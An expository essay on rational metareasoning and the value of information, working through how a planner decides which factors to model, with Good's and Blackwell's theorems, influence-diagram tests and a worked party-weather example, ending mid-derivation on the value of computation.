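# Rational metareasoning and the value of information: how a planner decides what to model

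## Why a planner must choose what to model

Rational metareasoning is a theory of how an agent with limited time and computing power should decide what to think about. It grew out of decision theory (the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty), economics and artificial intelligence. Its central idea is that thinking has benefits and drawbacks like any other activity, so an agent can choose its next thought by the same standard it uses to choose its next action. One use of the theory is to work out which features of the world are worth representing before making a plan.

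A planner here is anything that chooses actions by predicting their results, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. It predicts with a model, a simplified representation of what it could do, what might happen, and how good each result would be. A factor is any variable, distinction, dependency or option that the planner could include in the model or leave out. The scope of the model is the set of factors it includes.

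### A party and the weather

*Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (Poh and Horvitz, 1993) considers a host who must decide whether to hold a party outdoors or indoors when it may rain. The smallest useful model has two options and one uncertain variable, rain or sun, which gives four possible outcomes. To choose, the host needs a probability of rain and a judgement of how good each outcome is.

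She could also keep adding detail to the model. She could divide "rain" into drizzle, intermittent showers and a downpour, since some parties survive a drizzle. She could add options, such as using the porch or renting a tent, though Poh and Horvitz point out that nobody would bother with many of these if the weather were certain. She could include an expensive telephone service that gives very accurate forecasts, or wind speed, which has some bearing on the weather. Or she could leave the model's structure alone and think harder about the numbers for how likely rain is and how much she would mind being stuck inside on a sunny afternoon. Poh and Horvitz use "quantitative refinement" for work on the numbers, "conceptual refinement" for making categories and options finer or adding new ones, and "structural refinement" for adding or deleting dependencies. All three kinds of refinement count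 as factors.

The number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of factors a planner models. Four kinds of weather and four places to hold a party make sixteen outcomes. Adding wind at two levels makes thirty-two, and ten more two-valued factors, such as pollen, noisy neighbours and a soggy lawn, bring the total to 32,768. Choosing which factors to model is also a large problem, because twenty candidates allow a little over a million subsets. Gabaix (2011), in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, makes the same point about ordinary economic decisions. How much a person should spend depends in principle on his income, but also on GDP growth, interest rates in Hungary and the state of the Amazonian forest. Gabaix uses 10,000 as an illustrative number of such factors and thinks a sensible agent ignores most of them.

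Chess offers a roughly measured example. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who did most to start this line of thought, reported in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal variations. When he experimented with two middle-game positions, he examined fewer than 100 lines for each by searching for clearly won positions instead of evaluating everything.

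Even if all the factors are real, a planner shouldn't model every one, because the possible gain is limited while the work keeps growing with each factor added. However much the host learns, the party can't go better than the best one she could throw, so all the factors together can add no more than the gap between that and what her simple model already lets her expect. For each factor, she has to find out about it, fit it into the model, judge its probabilities and effects, and then solve a bigger problem. Most factors don't close any of the gap, since nothing she could learn about them would lead her to move the party. A host who insisted on including them all wouldn't finish before the guests arrived.

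It is just as easy to model too little. Poh and Horvitz warn that a model that is too small or too coarse can miss details that greatly affect the recommended action, and that people sometimes recognise an important distinction only days or months after building the model. So the host needs a way to tell which factors to include.

### Deciding, and deciding what to think about

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the planner's own lights. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

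EU(a) = Σ p(x) · u(a, x)

where a is the action, x runs over the possible states of the world (rain, sun), and u(a, x) is the utility of taking that action in that state. The standard advice is to take the action with the highest expected utility.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian call an agent perfectly rational if it always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent need not be omniscient, because the probabilities are its own beliefs. But computing the best action takes time, and the world changes in the meantime, so Russell and Subramanian conclude that no perfectly rational agent exists in any non-trivial environment. A program that would eventually find the best action may still be too slow to be useful. For example, a chess program that is sure to find the right move may take 10^50 times too long.

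This leaves the planner with two kinds of decision. At the object level, it decides what to do in the world, such as whether to use the patio or the living room. At the meta-level, it decides which reasoning to do, such as whether to consider wind speed, spend another ten minutes on the probability of rain, or stop and send out the invitations. *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement* (Horsch and Poole, 1999) separates the two levels by defining the object-level problem as the decision without regard to the resources that computation uses. It then gives every policy two values, one that ignores those resources and one that subtracts a penalty for using them, so a policy can score very well on the first and poorly on the second.

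The boundary between thinking and acting is not sharp. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which deals with AI agents that operate ordinary software through its windows and buttons, applies the same cost-benefit comparison to reasoning, tool use, evidence gathering and checking results. The agent may have to act in its environment to get an observation, and a single tool call may both return information and take an action. The host's call to the weather service also happens in the world and costs money. Whether to make it is still a meta-level question, since the call matters only for the choice of location that it informs.

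### The inclusion rule

The answer that rational metareasoning gives to the host is an inclusion rule: model a factor only if its expected value to the decision exceeds its cost. As an inequality, for a factor f,

S · v(f) > c(f)

S is the stakes, the multiplier on all utility differences between the decision's outcomes. v(f) is the expected gain, per unit of stakes, from choosing with factor f in the model instead of without it. c(f) is the cost of observing f, representing it and computing with it, in the same units as the gain.

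Whether a factor passes the test depends partly on the stakes. Suppose the host wonders whether to distinguish drizzle from downpour. For a birthday with six friends, it probably isn't worth the trouble. For a wedding with two hundred guests, the distinction may help her choice in the same way, so v(f) is unchanged, and the thinking still takes ten minutes. But a wrong choice would do far more harm, so the distinction now passes the test.

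v(f) has more traps in it. A factor can be true, interesting and causally important and still have a value of zero, if nothing the planner might learn about it would change what the planner does. The value also belongs to the factor given everything else in the model, so it can shift when another factor comes in. And it is an expectation, which the planner has to form beforehand. A host who leaves out the tent and gets soaked hasn't necessarily broken the rule. She may have judged the odds well and been unlucky.

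When no remaining factor passes the test, the planner should stop modelling and act. In *Defeasible Decisions*, Ronald Loui, who worked on formal argument in AI, wrote that a planner has a reason to perform an act now if the act is better than another under the present model and the model is not worth expanding. He added that the calculation showing the model is not worth expanding is itself defeasible, meaning that further argument can overturn it.

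To know whether wind speed is worth modelling, the host has to think about wind speed, a problem that has never been fully resolved in the theory. Russell and Subramanian observe that the meta-level problem is often harder than the object-level one it was meant to help solve. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that optimal reasoning at one level requires a great deal of computation at the level above, partly because the number of possibilities grows with each step. In practice, planners therefore apply the rule with rough estimates, and the same paper holds that some metareasoning can still do better than doing none or trying to do it optimally.

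### Where the rule came from

Simon encountered this problem in 1934–5 while studying how Milwaukee ran its public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department managed jointly. The two agency heads seemed to agree on their objectives but fought continually over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that his economics books suggested balancing the marginal return of one activity against that of the other. The agency heads couldn't do this because nobody could measure how spending affected results, and because one man saw a playground as a green space while the other saw it as a place for children to play together with adult guidance. This led Simon to bounded rationality, the study of how agents choose when their knowledge and powers of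 calculation are limited. His 1955 paper already covers the simplifications that an organism "may deliberately introduce into its model" to make the problem manageable.

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished two types of rationality, and people still use the distinction. Type I rationality maximizes expected utility without counting the resources used in thinking. Type II, in Good's words as Russell and Subramanian quote them, is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." The inclusion rule is a type II rule. Russell and Subramanian find the definition somewhat unclear, because it isn't obvious what the agent is maximizing over. If it must find the best possible deliberation for each decision, the search may use more resources than it saves. They prefer to ask which program does best on a given machine over all the situations it will meet, and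 they call this standard bounded optimality.

Ronald Howard at Stanford developed the method for calculating v(f) in his 1966 information value theory, which defines the value of a piece of information as how much better a decision maker can expect to choose with it than without it. Howard was thinking of outside information, such as a forecast or a test result. But *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints his paper alongside James Matheson's "The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation", so decision analysts had begun to measure the value of the analysis too.

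AI researchers then treated the output of a program's own computation as information with a value. Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, a dissertation that Howard supervised, describes a program named Protos that weighs the benefit of a better answer against the harm of delay to decide when to stop computing and act. Horvitz tested it on decisions in critical-care medicine, where a patient may get worse while the program runs, and found that spending part of a limited reasoning budget on choosing how to solve the problem can be worthwhile. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the general theory over the same years. *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarizes their proposal as selecting computations to maximize the rewards of the resulting decisions minus a penalty for the computations used.

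### Good enough, or best net of cost

Simon proposed satisficing, not the inclusion rule. A satisficer forms an aspiration about how good an option has to be, looks at options as they come up, and takes the first one that meets it. In Simon's example, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much.

The economist George Stigler later analysed search for a used car as ordinary optimization, in which the buyer keeps looking until the marginal cost of search equals its marginal return. Simon had shown the same equivalence mathematically, but he rejected it as an account of what people do. To optimize, a searcher must estimate the marginal costs and returns of search in a situation that is already too complicated for her, whereas satisficing doesn't require that estimate. Simon allowed that if aspirations rise when good options are plentiful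 and fall when they are scarce, satisficing might in the long run lead to the same choices as optimizing net of search costs.

If the host satisfices, she wants her guests dry and reasonably comfortable, sees that the living room will do, and stops. If she optimizes net of cost, she asks whether spending a few more minutes on the porch or the tent would improve the party by more than the minutes are worth, even if the living room is fine. Scope also changes for different reasons. In Simon's account, an agent that easily finds satisfactory options considers fewer of them, and one that keeps failing searches more widely. Under the inclusion rule, success and failure affect scope only by changing the estimates of value and cost.

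Simon thought that organisms in general don't know these costs. That is a good objection to the claim that planners apply the inclusion rule exactly. The rule can still be used as a standard for judging how well a planner chose its scope, though someone still has to estimate the numbers.

### Narrow or wide?

People can draw opposite lessons from that inequality about what happens as planners become more capable.

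A very capable planner may still keep a small model, because most factors have no bearing on most decisions. Extra computing power doesn't make Hungarian interest rates relevant to a garden party. A better planner might even use a smaller model than a worse one, because it recognises sooner which considerations can't change its choice. Gabaix's agent, which considers only the variables of first-order importance, is behaving sensibly and need not be slow or stupid.

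On the other reading, the inequality gives the conditions under which a planner should model more. The left side grows when the stakes rise, and the right side shrinks when computation uses fewer resources. New options can also raise v(f) from zero. A host with no tent has little reason to consider gusts of wind, but that changes if the host can rent one. As planners become more capable, all three changes plausibly happen together. If so, their earlier models were narrow because of their circumstances, and will widen as those circumstances change.

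Both readings accept the rule. Much of their disagreement is about the factors that a planner currently leaves out. If these factors have exactly zero value to the decision, raising the stakes will not bring them in, since any multiple of zero is zero. If their value is small but positive, the planner will include more of them as the stakes rise or as modeling them takes less effort. The rule may therefore keep a capable planner's model narrow, widen it predictably, or do either only under conditions that can be stated in advance. The result depends on which case is usual, and on how far whoever sets the planner's task, its options and the effort modeling takes can influence that.

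## Calculating what a factor is worth to a decision

For small decisions, a planner can use Howard's method to work out whether a factor it leaves out has no value or only a little. It first finds the best action on its present beliefs and notes that action's expected utility. For each thing the factor could turn out to be, it then finds the action that would be best and the expected utility of that action. It averages these utilities, weighting each by the present probability of that possibility. The factor's value is this average minus the expected utility of acting now.

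In Poh and Horvitz's example, an outdoor party scores 0 if it rains and 1 if it's sunny, while an indoor party scores 0.67 in rain and 0.57 in sun. The chance of rain is 0.4, so the outdoor party has an expected utility of 0.60 and the indoor party 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.61. A host who has to choose now would hold the party indoors, by a margin of only 0.01.

Suppose she could know the weather beforehand. If rain is coming, she stays indoors and gets 0.67. If sun is coming, she moves outdoors and gets 1. Before she finds out, she can expect 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.868. Knowing the weather is therefore worth 0.868 − 0.61 = 0.258. This is the value of perfect information, the value of learning a variable exactly:

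VPI = Σ p(x) · max_a u(a, x) − max_a Σ p(x) · u(a, x)

where max_a means "take the best action". Both terms use the same probabilities and utilities. In the left-hand term the host chooses after learning the weather, and in the right-hand term she chooses before.

We can also get 0.258 more quickly. Without foresight the host would stay indoors, so foresight helps her only when it's sunny. The chance of sun is 0.6, and moving outdoors then gains her 0.43, so foresight is worth 0.6 × 0.43 = 0.258. In general, the value of learning something is the chance that it changes the action times the average improvement when it does.

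If the difference between a washed-out garden party and a sunny one is worth $1,000 to the host, a perfect forecast is worth about $258. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) also calls such a sum the "value of clairvoyance", and notes that this figure only approximates the true value of the information, partly because paying for a forecast leaves the host with less money, which can change how much she minds the other outcomes.

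### Evidence that may be wrong

Real forecasts are less reliable. For evidence e, such as a forecast of rain or of sun, the value of information is

VOI = Σ p(e) · max_a Σ p(x|e) · u(a, x) − max_a Σ p(x) · u(a, x)

where p(x|e) is the probability of weather x once the host has heard forecast e. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies it.

A forecaster who is right 80 percent of the time, whatever the weather, predicts rain with probability 0.44. The host's chance of rain then rises to 0.73, so she stays indoors and expects 0.643. If he predicts sun, her chance of rain drops to 0.14, so she moves outdoors and expects 0.857. The average is 0.763, so the forecast is worth 0.153. A forecast that is right 60 percent of the time is worth 0.048. One that is right half the time is worth nothing, because her chance of rain stays at 0.4 whatever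 the prediction. One that is right only 20 percent of the time is also worth 0.153 if she knows its accuracy, because she can reverse the predictions.

A weather forecast can't be worth more than knowing the weather for certain, so the value of perfect information is a good first screen. If even perfect knowledge of a factor would be worth less than the effort of investigating it, the host can drop the factor without asking how reliable her sources are.

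Foresight about the weather is worth most to the host, 0.262, when the chance of rain is about 0.391, because the two locations are then equally good. She is most uncertain about the weather when the chance of rain is 0.5, but foresight is then worth 0.215, so the most uncertain factor is not necessarily the most valuable to learn about. At a 0.9 chance of rain, foresight is worth 0.043.

### Good's theorem

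None of these values is negative, and for an ideal agent none can be. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that when information is free, an ideal agent expects at least as much utility from choosing after getting it as from choosing before.

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised about betting on a horse. A bettor can work out the horse's chance of winning from the jockey alone, or from the jockey and everything else she knows. Ayer asked why she should prefer the probability based on more evidence if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces several earlier versions of Good's answer. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published one in 1931. Frank Ramsey had sketched another in the 1920s, in a manuscript published much later as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

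The proof takes a few lines. For an action a and a possible result e, let

g(a, e) = Σ p(x) · p(e|x) · u(a, x)

This is the part of a's expected utility that comes from the cases where the result is e. Adding it up over all the results gives the whole expected utility of a. So an agent who chooses now gets max_a Σ g(a, e), with the sum running over results, and an agent who waits gets Σ max_a g(a, e). Let a* be the best action now. For every result e, the best action given e does at least as well as a*, because a* is still available:

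max_a g(a, e) ≥ g(a*, e)

Adding these inequalities over all the results gives the theorem. The gain is strictly positive unless some single action is best whatever the result.

Good's theorem is about expectations, so free information can still turn out badly. There is an 8 percent chance that the 80 percent forecaster predicts sun and it rains. The host then holds the party outdoors and it gets soaked, whereas without the forecast she would have held it indoors.

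In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the assumptions behind the proof. Getting the information must not change the state of the world or the available actions. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. The agent must also be certain that it will revise its beliefs properly and then take the best action, since an agent that knows it always picks the worst option after doing research has no reason to do any.

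Good's theorem also depends on how the agent assesses actions. It fails on evidential decision theory, where an action is as good as the outcomes one would expect on learning that one had taken it, even if the action doesn't cause them. Skyrms shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take a clear box containing $1,000. She offers you a free look inside the opaque box before you choose, and warns you that her predictions are just as accurate for people who look. If you looked, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque one is empty. So an evidential decision theorist turns down the free look.

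Other exceptions don't need a predictor. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a host who will say only that the chance of rain is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and points out that the theorem assumes the evidence doesn't itself affect how good the outcomes are. That assumption fails when someone finds the guest list for her own surprise party, because the free information makes the party worse.

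These exceptions seem rare in ordinary planning, and in one respect the theorem is more general than Good's proof suggests. Adding a factor to a model often means thinking about it without observing anything new. Skyrms argues that the theorem still holds when an agent changes its mind through thought alone, provided that the agent regards the change as a way of learning. This requires the agent's present probability to equal the average of the probabilities it might end up with. For example, if the host expects ten minutes' thought to raise her probability of rain on average, she should raise it now.

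The reason is visible in a graph of the expected utility of the host's best action against the chance of rain. The line for outdoors slopes steeply down and the line for indoors slopes gently up. The best action follows whichever line is higher, which makes a lopsided V. Any process that spreads her belief around its current value, such as from 0.4 to either 0.3 or 0.5, gives an average height on the V at least as great as the starting height. The average is greater only if the possible beliefs fall on both sides of the bottom of the V, where the best action changes.

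### Comparing two sources of information

Good's theorem compares learning something with learning nothing. It also helps a planner with limited time to know which of two factors to investigate, preferably without working through every decision it might face. David Blackwell's theorem gives the exact condition under which the two factors can be compared that way.

The theorem uses the idea of garbling, which means passing a report through extra noise that is unrelated to the facts. Suppose the host gets the 80 percent forecast from a neighbour who reverses it one time in four. His version is a garbling of the forecast and is right 65 percent of the time. As stated in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017), the theorem is that one source is at least as good as another for every utility function and every set of starting probabilities if and only if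 the second is a garbling of the first.

One direction is easy to prove. If the host has the original forecast, she can reverse it one time in four herself, then do whatever she would have done after hearing the neighbour's version. So the original can't be worse for her than the neighbour's version.

The converse is harder. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves it by considering all the ways a source lets an agent match actions to states of the world. If one source allows a pattern that the other doesn't, then by a theorem of geometry, some set of utilities makes that pattern score higher than anything the other source allows, so the first source is strictly better for some decision. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) proved the easy direction, but proved the converse only for problems with two possible states. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*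 (1953) credits Sherman and Stein with the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and removes that restriction.

Good's inequality follows from the easy direction of Blackwell's theorem, because an agent can garble any report into no information by throwing it away. The ceiling on forecasts also follows, because a forecast of the weather is a garbling of the weather. The theorem is also linked to the V-shaped graph, because a more informative source spreads the agent's later beliefs more widely, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains.

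Most pairs of factors are not related by garbling, and for those pairs, which factor is better depends on the decision. The factor that carries more information can be worth less. Rauh and colleagues give an example with three states, which have probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. In the first state, no action earns a reward. In the second, one action earns a reward of 1, and in the third, the other action does. The agent can look at one of two signals. By the standard measure of information, one signal carries about 0.66 bits about the state and the other about 0.31. But the agent's expected reward is 3/8 with the more informative signal and 1/2 with the less informative one. The more informative signal is good at detecting the first state, where the agent's choice makes no difference.

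An agent who looks at neither signal also expects 3/8, by always taking the action that pays in the second state. So the signal with twice the information is worth nothing for this decision.

### The value of refining a model

Howard's formula covers things that the host could find out about the world. Poh and Horvitz apply the same reasoning to changes in the model itself. Let μ_k be the expected utility that action k will turn out to have after some piece of modelling work. The host doesn't know μ_k yet, but she can put a probability distribution on it. The value of refinement, the expected gain from extending the model before acting on it, is then

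EVR = E[max_k μ_k] − max_k E[μ_k]

where E is the average over her distribution. As before, she chooses after the work in one term and before it in the other.

The method's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the distribution. Poh and Horvitz suggest asking the decision maker for a quick estimate of what she would say after thorough reflection. They suspect that experienced analysts already have a good sense of how much a given kind of work tends to change a model, and propose that automated systems could collect statistics on these changes.

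They then calculate the values of four refinements of the party model. Three of the published values are wrong, and the errors change which refinement looks best.

**Sharper probabilities.** The host thinks that more careful reflection could put the chance of rain anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, with every value equally likely. She would move the party outdoors if her estimate fell below 0.391, which has a 45 percent chance of happening. Poh and Horvitz calculate that the reflection is worth 0.0224. They round the switching point to 0.38, and without rounding the value is 0.0227.

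**Sharper preferences.** Here she reconsiders how much she would enjoy an indoor party. Her score for rain could come out anywhere from 0.62 to 0.72, and her score for sun anywhere from 0.52 to 0.62. The published value is 0.02733. The calculation uses the wrong half of the probability distribution for part of the range, so that the probabilities add up to 1.04. With that fixed, the value is about 0.0043. (Poh and Horvitz also treat the distribution as a triangle when it has a flat top, and the exact shape gives 0.0044.)

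**Finer categories.** She splits rain into drizzle and downpour, each with a probability of 0.2, and has to judge how good each location would be in both. The published value of this split is 0.3008, which is impossible because, on the ranges given, neither location can have an expected utility above 0.63. The best choice before the split already has 0.62, so the gain can't be more than 0.01. The correct value is about 0.0008. The published calculation puts the expected utility after the split at 0.9208, probably a slip for 0.6208.

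She considers adding the porch as a new option. She estimates its expected utility at 0.614, just below the 0.62 for outdoors. If she were sure of that estimate, adding the porch would be worth nothing. It has value because further thought has a one-in-four chance of showing that the porch is better than outdoors. Poh and Horvitz calculate this value as 0.00568, but they let the porch's expected utility range from 0.564 to 0.664, while their assumptions only allow 0.594 to 0.634. The correct value is about 0.0011.

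| What the host does | Published value | Recomputed value | Chance that it changes her plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the weather exactly | not given | 0.258 | 60% |
| Sharpens the chance of rain | 0.0224 | 0.0227 | 45% |
| Sharpens her preferences | 0.02733 | 0.0044 | 33% |
| Adds the porch | 0.00568 | 0.0011 | 25% |
| Splits rain into drizzle and downpour | 0.3008 | 0.0008 | 17% |

Based on the published numbers, the host should start by splitting rain into finer categories. Based on the corrected numbers, that is the least valuable thing she could do, and she should think about how likely rain is instead. The inputs are made up, so they aren't evidence that fine categories are generally useless. But two experts made these mistakes in a problem with only two locations and one uncertain variable, which shows how easily a planner can get its priorities backwards.

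The first three rows aren't directly comparable with the last two because they start from different models. The first three start from the simple model, where indoors leads with 0.61. The last two start from a model that already distinguishes drizzle from downpour, where outdoors leads with 0.62 because an outdoor party in a drizzle scores 0.10 instead of 0. Writing down a rough score for drizzle has therefore already changed the plan. Compared with the indoor party she would otherwise have held, separating drizzle from downpour is worth about 0.011, and nearly all of that comes from the rough score rather than from careful thought about it. Perhaps most of a factor's value often comes from a rough first look, though one example can't establish that.

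The remaining kind of refinement is a new dependency, such as the effect of wind speed on rain. Poh and Horvitz give a formula for this but no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the chance of a strong wind is 0.5, and the chance of rain is 0.6 with a strong wind and 0.2 without. The overall chance of rain is still 0.4. If the host adds wind to her model but can't check it before deciding, she gains nothing, because she still stays indoors, with an expected value of 0.61. If she can check it, she stays indoors on a windy day, with an expected value of 0.63, and goes outdoors on a calm one, with 0.80. The average is 0.715, so wind is now worth 0.105. Modelling wind without checking it could still have helped if working through the two cases had led her to revise her 0.4 estimate of the chance of rain.

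### When a factor is worth nothing

The proof of Good's theorem shows that a factor is worth nothing to a decision if the same action would be best whatever the planner learned about the factor.

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.8, and the 80 percent forecaster is available. If he predicts sun, the host's estimate of the chance of rain drops to 0.5, which is a big change in the most important variable in her model. But at 0.5 she still prefers to be indoors, by 0.62 to 0.50, so she would stay indoors whatever he said. His forecast is therefore worth nothing, although a perfect one would be worth 0.086.

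Or suppose there is an even chance of a power cut that would lower the score of the party by 0.3 wherever she holds it. The power cut matters more to how the party goes than most of the things she has been thinking about. But it takes the same amount off both locations, so it can't affect the choice between them, and she should leave it out of her model. (If she could also postpone the party, it might belong there.)

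Some factors are worth nothing because of what the planner already knows. If the host will learn for certain whether it will rain, learning what kind of rain is of no further use, because indoors is the best choice either way. In a downpour, indoors is worth 0.72, the porch 0.22 and outdoors 0. In a drizzle, the same options are worth 0.62, 0.42 and 0.10.

A planner has to be careful about adding such zeros together, since two factors that are each worth nothing alone can be valuable together.

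### Finding zeros from a diagram

Checking every possible answer takes work, and doing it for each of Gabaix's 10,000 factors would defeat the purpose of choosing which ones to model. A planner can rule out many factors without any numbers by using a diagram of what affects what.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect nodes for ordinary variables, decisions and utilities. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the planner sees that variable before choosing. In the party example, location is the decision and the guests' enjoyment is the utility. Arrows run from wind to weather, and from both weather and location to enjoyment.

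To test whether wind could be worth knowing, we add an arrow from wind to location, as if the host could check the wind first. We then look for an open path from wind to enjoyment, given the location and everything else the host sees before choosing. One such path runs through the weather, so knowing the wind could have value. If the host already sees the weather, that path is closed, and knowing the wind as well would not help her choose. If wind can also blow the tablecloths away, a direct arrow runs from wind to enjoyment, and knowing the wind could have value again.

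Two variables are d-separated when no open path connects them. A path may follow arrows in either direction. A chain, A → B → C, or a fork, A ← B → C, is open until the planner sees B. A collider, A → B ← C, is closed until the planner sees B or something that B affects. For example, rain and a sprinkler may be independent, but once the host sees that the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely.

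Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, an applicant's race affects which high school she attended, the school affects the quality of her education, and her education affects her grade. The predictor is given the high school and the applicant's gender, and its utility is accuracy. High school passes the test, but gender fails because no path in the diagram links it to the grade. Race also fails, because it affects the grade only through the high school, which the predictor already has. If the university hides the school from the predictor, race passes.

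Researchers already knew that a factor that fails the test has no value, whatever the numbers are. Everitt and colleagues proved that in diagrams with one decision, a factor that passes has positive value for some numbers, so no test that uses only the arrows can do better for such diagrams. The proof has to show that the expected utility of the best choice changes, not only that the factor and the utility are related.

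van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extend the result to several decisions, as long as the planner can always choose well at one decision without knowing what rule it followed at earlier ones. A planner that remembers everything meets this condition. The test now has to run repeatedly, because removing one useless arrow into a decision can make another arrow useless. The result doesn't cover a planner's memory of its own past choices. If it can settle on a fixed choice beforehand, it has no need to look back and see what it chose.

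The smallest example in their paper is a variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a decision that scores 1 if it matches the variable and 0 otherwise. A planner that sees the variable always scores 1, while one that doesn't scores 0.5 on average, so seeing it is worth 0.5. The same three nodes and arrows also fit a variable that is 1 in 99 cases out of 100, but seeing that variable is worth only 0.01.

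So the test can show that a factor is worthless, but not how much a factor is worth if it passes. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that someone has to know the causal relationships before drawing the diagram. The test also can't detect when a factor is worthless only because of the particular numbers in the problem. For example, a forecast passes the test even when the chance of rain is 0.8 and the host would make the same choice whatever the forecast. If the chance of rain falls to 0.4, the same forecast is worth 0.153. Gender, by contrast, is useless to the grade predictor whatever the probabilities are, as long as the diagram is right.

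## Pricing computation and deciding when to stop

A factor that passes the diagram test must still be worth its cost. The cost term in the inclusion rule, c(f), covers observing the factor, representing it and solving the larger model. It must also cover delay, since the tent company may take another booking while the host is thinking.

Poh and Horvitz subtract costs like these from the value of refinement to get a net value. For a refinement R that takes time t,

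NEVR(R, t) = EVR(R, t) − C_a(t_a) − C_c(Δt_c)

Here t_a is the time the planner spends assessing the new numbers, and Δt_c is the extra time it needs to solve the larger model. C_a and C_c convert those times into the units of the decision. If the refinement includes a paid observation, the planner also subtracts the fee.

Suppose the host values her time at $30 an hour, each refinement takes ten minutes, and the gap between a washed-out garden party and a sunny one is still worth $1,000. Each refinement then costs her $5. Refining her estimate of the chance of rain is worth $22.70, a net gain of $17.70, so she should do it. Refining her preferences is worth $4.40, adding the porch $1.10, and splitting rain into categories $0.80, so she should skip all three.

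Which cost matters most depends on the planner. Poh and Horvitz say that when a consultant builds a model with a client, the cost of solving a larger model is usually insignificant compared with the cost of the assessments. For a program that already has the assessments, solving the model may take nearly all the time.

### Thinking while the patient waits

In a hospital, delay can be the main drawback of computing for longer. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) considers a program that advises doctors on a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and the doctors must decide whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If they ventilate her unnecessarily, weaning her off may take a long time, with a high risk of a fatal disease such as pneumonia. If she needs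 the ventilator and doesn't get it immediately, her heart may stop. To calculate the probability of respiratory failure from the symptoms it already has, the program must work through a large network of medical knowledge. In the worst case, this time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Horvitz and colleagues treat the probability the program would compute, if it had time to finish, as an unknown quantity. Before it finishes, the program can assign probabilities to the possible results, and these are enough to estimate the value of finishing.

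Suppose, for illustration, that correctly leaving the patient alone scores 1, ventilating her needlessly scores 0.6, ventilating her promptly when she is in failure scores 0.8, and leaving her in failure untreated scores 0.2. Suppose also that the finished calculation will put the probability of failure at either 0.2 or 0.7, and that the two are equally likely. If the program has to advise now, it should use the average, 0.45, and recommend the ventilator, with an expected score of 0.69. If it could finish instantly, it would recommend leaving her alone after an answer of 0.2, with an expected score of 0.84, and ventilating her after an answer of 0.7, with an expected score of 0.74. Those two scores average 0.79, so finishing instantly would be worth 0.10 more than advising now.

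But the calculation takes time, and ventilating a patient in respiratory failure does less good the longer she waits. If the score for treating her has dropped from 0.8 to 0.7 by the time the calculation is done, finishing it is worth only 0.065. If the score has dropped to 0.5, the program does slightly better by advising immediately.

### How a computation can be worth anything

That calculation has value because it works out what the patient's symptoms imply, even though it uses no information about her that the program didn't already have.

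*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* distinguishes computational uncertainty, which comes from not having processed the available data enough, from empirical uncertainty, which comes from not having enough data. For example, a tennis robot can improve its shot by using its sensors to learn more about the ball's position and speed, or by spending longer simulating the ball's flight from the readings it already has. An agent that was perfectly rational in Russell and Subramanian's sense would act as if it had already finished every calculation, so it would have no computational uncertainty and further computation would have no value to it.

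The value of a computation is how much one more step of reasoning is expected to improve the chosen action, minus that step's cost. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, derived a formula for the value of a single step of game search. Their program for the board game Othello chose its steps in order of estimated value. It soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips moves that cannot affect the choice, and it examined significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same function to judge positions, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine. The world chess champion Garry Kasparov was even more selective. *Learning to select computations* cites estimates that he examined about three positions a second when he narrowly lost to Deep Blue, which examined 200 million.

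A small example shows how the value behaves. Option A is worth 10 for certain. Option B has an estimated value of 8, with normally distributed uncertainty around it, and a calculation would reveal B's value exactly. The planner would choose A now, so the calculation helps only if B turns out to be worth more than 10. If the standard deviation is σ, the expected gain before cost is

σ · φ(2/σ) − 2 · Φ(−2/σ)

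where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point under it. The 2 is the gap between the options.

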